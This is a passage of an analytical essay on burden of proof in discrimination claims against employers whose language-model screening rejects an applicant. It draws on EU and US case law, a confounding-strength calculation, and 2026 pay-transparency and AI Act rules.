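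In *Dr. Pamela Mary Enderby v Frenchay Health Authority* (1993), the CJEU shifted the burden of proof to the employer even though the pay system was not opaque. Enderby, a speech therapist in Britain's National Health Service, earned £10,106 a year, while a principal pharmacist earned £14,106. Speech therapists were almost all women, and most pharmacists were men. The two professions had negotiated their pay separately, with no sign of discrimination in either process. The Court still required the employer to justify the gap, provided the two jobs were of equal value and the statistics covered enough people and did not reflect chance or a short-term fluctuation.

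The employer also had to account for the size of the gap. A shortage of pharmacists might justify paying them more, but if a national court could work out how much of the gap was due to the shortage, only that part was justified. In hiring, this would mean an operator could not explain a large difference in acceptance rates by naming a strength that accounts for only a small part of it.

### The exception for experience

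In *Danfoss*, the Court had exempted one criterion, length of service, from the need for special justification, because experience generally helps people do their jobs better. The CJEU's *B. F. Cadman v Health & Safety Executive* (2006) tested that exemption. Cadman, a British inspector, earned £35,129, while four men in the same pay band earned between £39,125 and £44,183. All four had served longer, partly in more junior posts.

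The Court kept the exemption as a general rule, but if a worker provides evidence that raises serious doubts about whether longer service improves performance in a particular job, the employer must prove that it does. Where pay depends on a formal evaluation of jobs, the employer does not also have to show that any individual became better at the work over the years.

Nothing in *Cadman* exempts an employer from proving that it used the criterion it cites. An operator could cite the case in defence of "too little experience", since experience is the one criterion that courts will usually accept without proof. But the pay system in *Cadman* clearly did reward length of service, and the dispute was about whether experience was a suitable criterion. R doubts that experience had anything to do with the rejection.

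### What an applicant must show first

Later EU directives extended the burden rule to hiring, and to discrimination based on race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. An applicant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. Dawson explains that showing the successful candidate was of a different age is probably not enough, but it may be enough if the rejected applicant was also better qualified and otherwise similar. R has more experience than B but a lower test score, so the comparison with B alone would probably not shift the burden, even if they belonged to different ethnic groups. A large set of reruns in which only the surname changed would be much better evidence.

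Applicants often can't get the evidence they need for this first step. Dawson describes the case of a Ms Meister, who applied for a job in Germany, was rejected, and asked for the file of the person hired, who is B in R's terms. The Court ruled in 2012 that she had no right to it, but that a national court could take into account an employer's refusal to provide any information.

An unsupported explanation can also count against the party that offers it. In another case Dawson discusses, a Bulgarian electricity company installed meters 6 to 7 metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, instead of at the usual 1.7 metres. It said residents tampered with meters, but when the national court asked for evidence, it replied that this was common knowledge. The Court allowed the national court to consider the company's failure to provide evidence when deciding whether to presume discrimination.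 An operator that insists B had strengths but will not identify them might get the same response.

### When stating a reason is enough

American courts ask less of employers in cases about intentional discrimination. The usual test comes from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), in which a company refused to rehire Percy Green, a Black mechanic who had taken part in protests against it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Two Justices Back Critics of Pretext in Job Discrimination Test* (2025), the worker first shows that they belong to a protected group, were qualified, and suffered an adverse decision in circumstances that suggest bias. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for the decision. Finally, the worker must produce evidence that this reason is a pretext, meaning it was not the real one.

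The employer bears only a burden of production. "Too little experience" would satisfy it, and a language model can produce such a reason for every rejection. R would then have to discredit the reason. The Supreme Court suggested that Green find out whether the company had kept or rehired white employees who had done comparably serious things, which is a consistency test. An operator could respond to such a test with the holistic defence, and R would have the burden of overcoming it.

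In June 2025, Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, criticised this test in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*. Thomas wrote that requiring proof of pretext "demands more than the text of Title VII", the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans discrimination at work. An employer may, for example, have both a genuine reason and a discriminatory one. The federal appeals court in New York has held that workers who claim such mixed motives need not show pretext. By contrast, according to Bloomberg Government, the Fifth Circuit requires evidence both that the stated reason is false and that discrimination was the real one.

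The second step has critics too. Sandra Sperino, a law professor who has studied how courts apply the test, told Bloomberg Government that courts draw inferences from the employer's reason without full proof of it. She thinks this conflicts with the ordinary rules for deciding whether a case should go to trial.

Two justices can't change the test by themselves. If the full Court dropped the pretext requirement, R could present B's acceptance alongside all the other evidence without first disproving "too little experience". But R would still have to prove discrimination. The critics want to remove an obstacle for workers, not to make employers prove their reasons.

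### A supervisor's fifty or a hundred things

In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a selection process with no written criteria. According to the opinions, reproduced on FindLaw, Clara Watson, a Black bank employee, applied for four promotions, and white supervisors chose a white candidate each time. One supervisor testified that he could not give any factor a specific weight because "fifty or a hundred things" might enter into a decision.

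All eight justices who took part agreed that Watson could bring a disparate-impact claim, which challenges a process by its effects and doesn't require proof that anyone intended to discriminate. The Court had previously allowed such claims against standardised requirements like tests and diplomas. If subjective processes were exempt, an employer could keep a test that excluded Black applicants, add a short interview, and call the whole process subjective.

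The justices disagreed about what the bank would have to prove. Justice O'Connor, writing for four of them, worried that employers would adopt racial quotas to avoid bad statistics. She wanted employees to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity. She also thought employers would often find subjective criteria easier to defend than tests, since many jobs require qualities that nobody can measure. Under her approach, the employer had to produce evidence that its practice served a legitimate business purpose, but did not have to persuade the court that it did.

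Justice Blackmun, joined by two others, replied that once an employee has shown a significant disparity, the employer must persuade the court that the process is related to the job. He thought vague criteria should make this harder, since making it easier would give employers a reason to abandon carefully designed criteria for "the shelter of vague generalities". The same argument applies to pre-registered weights, because publishing them gives critics something to test. A court that demands less proof from an operator that hasn't registered any is therefore discouraging registration.

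Blackmun also showed how an employee might test a claimed strength. The bank had allegedly preferred Kevin Brown to Watson partly because of his greater supervisory experience. Six months after his promotion, a reviewer rated him as only close to competent. The review is evidence about whether the bank's process picked good supervisors, though it does not show why the bank chose Brown.

The Supreme Court adopted something close to O'Connor's view in 1989, and Congress reversed it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. An employer whose practice has a disparate impact must now persuade the court that the practice is job-related and necessary. If an employee shows that the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. An employee could use that provision to challenge a language model that turns a résumé into a decision in one step.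 But the employer only has to justify the process, so it could win without explaining why the model selected B over R.

### How common a hidden strength would have to be

When a court asks an employer to explain a gap between two groups, it needs to know how large a hidden strength would have to be to account for the gap. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered a similar question in 1959, during the dispute over whether smoking causes lung cancer. Sceptics suggested that some unknown trait might make people both smoke and get cancer. Cornfield's group showed that if smokers had nine times the risk of non-smokers and smoking had no effect, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

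The same reasoning works for hiring. Suppose a model accepts 40% of men and 20% of women among applicants whose files are alike on every named factor. The operator says that sex made no difference, and that more of the men had one particular unstated strength. Let $p_1$ be the share of men with that strength and $p_0$ the share of women. Let $a$ be the acceptance rate for applicants who have it and $b$ the rate for those who don't. If sex really made no difference, $a$ and $b$ are the same for both sexes, so

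$$0.40 = b + p_1(a-b), \qquad 0.20 = b + p_0(a-b)$$

Subtracting $b$ from both sides of each equation and dividing the first by the second gives

$$\frac{p_1}{p_0} = \frac{0.40-b}{0.20-b} \geq 2$$

The strength must therefore be at least twice as common among the men. Exactly twice is enough only if nobody is accepted without it. If 10% of applicants who lack it are accepted, it must be three times as common among the men, and if 15% are, five times.

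The operator can choose any weight for the hidden strength and still fail this test. Suppose it names excellent references, and an auditor finds them in 30% of the men's files and 25% of the women's. Even if the model accepted everyone with excellent references and nobody else, the acceptance rates would be only 5 points apart. References can therefore explain at most 5 of the 20 points. If a court followed the approach in *Enderby*, the operator would still have to justify the other 15.

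The condition limits the effect of a single strength, but several strengths together can have a larger effect. Suppose the model accepts only applicants with both excellent references and a relevant degree. Suppose also that 60% of the men and 40% of the women have each strength, and that the two are independent within each group. Each strength is only 1.5 times as common among the men, but 36% of the men and 16% of the women have both, so the combination is 2.25 times as common. An operator that relies on a combination should have to name it, so the auditor can count how many people in each group have it.

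Passing the test shows only that the named strength could explain the gap. To find out whether that strength influenced the verdicts, someone has to edit files and rerun the model. The court must also rule out chance. With 20 files in each group, rates of 40% and 20% mean 8 acceptances against 4, a difference that chance could easily produce. The condition can't settle the dispute between R and B, because individual applicants don't have acceptance rates.

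### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's clearest recent rule on the burden of proof covers pay. Under the 2023 Pay Transparency Directive, in the text published by the Council of the EU, the burden still shifts to the employer once a worker establishes facts that suggest pay discrimination. Article 18 adds a rule for employers that have not carried out the directive's transparency duties, which include making their criteria for setting pay accessible. Such an employer must prove that it did not discriminate, unless it proves that its failure was minor and clearly unintentional. Mondaq's *Ireland Postpones Pay Transparency* notes that when this rule applies, the worker generally doesn't have to make an initial case.

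Courts hearing these claims must also be able to order employers to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information if it is protected. A worker who has no actual colleague to compare themselves with may use statistics or show how the employer would have treated someone else in the same position. If a model had set the pay, rerunning it on an edited file would be a natural way to show this.

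The deadline for putting the directive into national law was 7 June 2026, and most countries missed it. Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026) reported in September that only Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia had fully done so. Germany also missed the deadline. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *EU Pay Transparency Directive* (2026), dated 1 December, provisions that are sufficiently precise and unconditional already bind public employers there. For private employers, courts can only interpret existing German law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows.

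The new rule covers pay, so it doesn't apply to R's complaint about being rejected, but it is still a useful model for hiring law. An operator could keep the ordinary burden of proof on applicants by publishing its criteria and keeping records, and would take on that burden itself if it did neither.

EU data protection law gives R a better claim to an explanation, because it entitles people affected by automated decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved. In the CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had given a negative score to a customer who wanted a mobile phone contract. The Court ruled, in a passage quoted in Datenschutz-Notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, that she could require the agency to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The agency could not satisfy this requirement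 by giving her only a complex formula, but it might do so by telling her how far different data would have changed the result.

That comes close to the but-for reading of R's rationale. R could ask how many more years of experience would have led to acceptance, and the operator could find out by rerunning the file with more years added. The words "actually applied" also suggest that a fluent explanation from the model is not enough unless someone has checked that it is faithful. But the right covers automated decisions, so an operator may argue that a human recruiter made the real choice. The right also entitles R to an explanation without making the operator prove in court that the explanation is true.

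Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects someone. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that screen job applicants are on the Act's high-risk list.

It is unclear whether R can use Article 86 yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems in employment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But the provision that classifies systems as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, so an operator can argue that Article 86 has nothing to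 apply to until December 2027. The duties to keep automatic logs are also in the delayed sections, and R might need those logs to reconstruct the decision. Article 86 itself does not shift the burden of proof.

In the United States, *Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether job applicants can sue the company that supplies employers' screening software. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says that employers using Workday's software rejected him more than 100 times. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let his disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

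Mobley's approach avoids some of R's difficulties, because a disparate-impact claim doesn't require him to find out why any particular application was rejected. If applicants show that the software disadvantages older people, the defendant can answer that the difference resulted from a reasonable factor other than age. In *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the defendant has to prove this rather than just name a factor.

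### Cost, secrecy and honest judgment

Proving its case will cost an operator money. Saving the prompt, the file and the rationale is cheap, but keeping access to an old model may depend on the vendor, and a small employer has little power over a vendor's terms. If the vendor retires the model, the employer could lose a case over a sound decision because it can't rerun the file. A court could reduce this risk by accepting other evidence, such as a dated record of how the model scored all the applicants. It could also excuse a minor failure to keep records, as the Pay Transparency Directive does. An operator would not have to defend every rejection, because an applicant must first give the court some reason to suspect the decision.

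Trade secrets are a weaker objection. An operator can name B's test score without revealing how its software works. If a dispute depends on how the software works, Stibbe's *CJEU confirms “right of explanation”* explains that under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling a court or authority can obtain the protected information and balance the interests itself. B's privacy is harder to protect, because B never agreed to let R see the file. The operator could give the file to the court or an independent auditor, who would run the edited versions and tell R only the results.

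Shifting the burden of proof to operators may also make honest ones lose because they can't prove they were right. Suppose 100 applicants challenge their rationales, 20 of the rationales are false, and the evidence correctly settles 70 of the cases. If the same proportion are false in the remaining 30, 6 of those rationales are false and 24 are true. Then 6 applicants wrongly lose if applicants bear the burden, compared with 24 operators if operators bear it.

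This is a good argument against shifting the burden whenever someone complains, but it is weaker if the shift leads operators to keep better evidence. If only 5 cases then remained unsettled, with the same mix of true and false rationales, 4 operators would wrongly lose, fewer than the original 6 wrong results. Requiring applicants to produce some evidence first should also raise the share of false rationales among the cases that reach this stage. If half the rationales in the unsettled cases were false, both rules would produce the same number of wrong results.

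O'Connor's worry about quotas is a version of the same objection. An operator might quietly equalise acceptance rates between groups, or stop considering qualities such as leadership because they are hard to prove. Blackmun accepted that some jobs might require nearly complete discretion in hiring, but he wanted employers to show that theirs did. That seems fair to an employer with a good reason for relying on judgment, though it helps less when an employer is right about an individual candidate and can't explain why.

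Operators might also respond by having their models write long, cautious rationales designed for court. This is mainly a danger where stating a reason is enough. If the operator has to prove every reason it relies on, listing more reasons only gives it more to prove.

The main argument for placing the burden on the operator is that it has the evidence. It holds both files and can rerun them through the model, which R can't do without its help. The old complaint that employers can't prove how they exercised their judgment has less force when a model made the decision, because a human supervisor who weighed fifty or a hundred things could not rerun the decision as the operator can.

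Because the operator controls the tests, it can also choose which ones to report. It could try twenty edits and show the court only the one that supports its account. The court should therefore decide on the edits, the number of runs and the model version before anyone runs the files, and require the operator to hand over every result.
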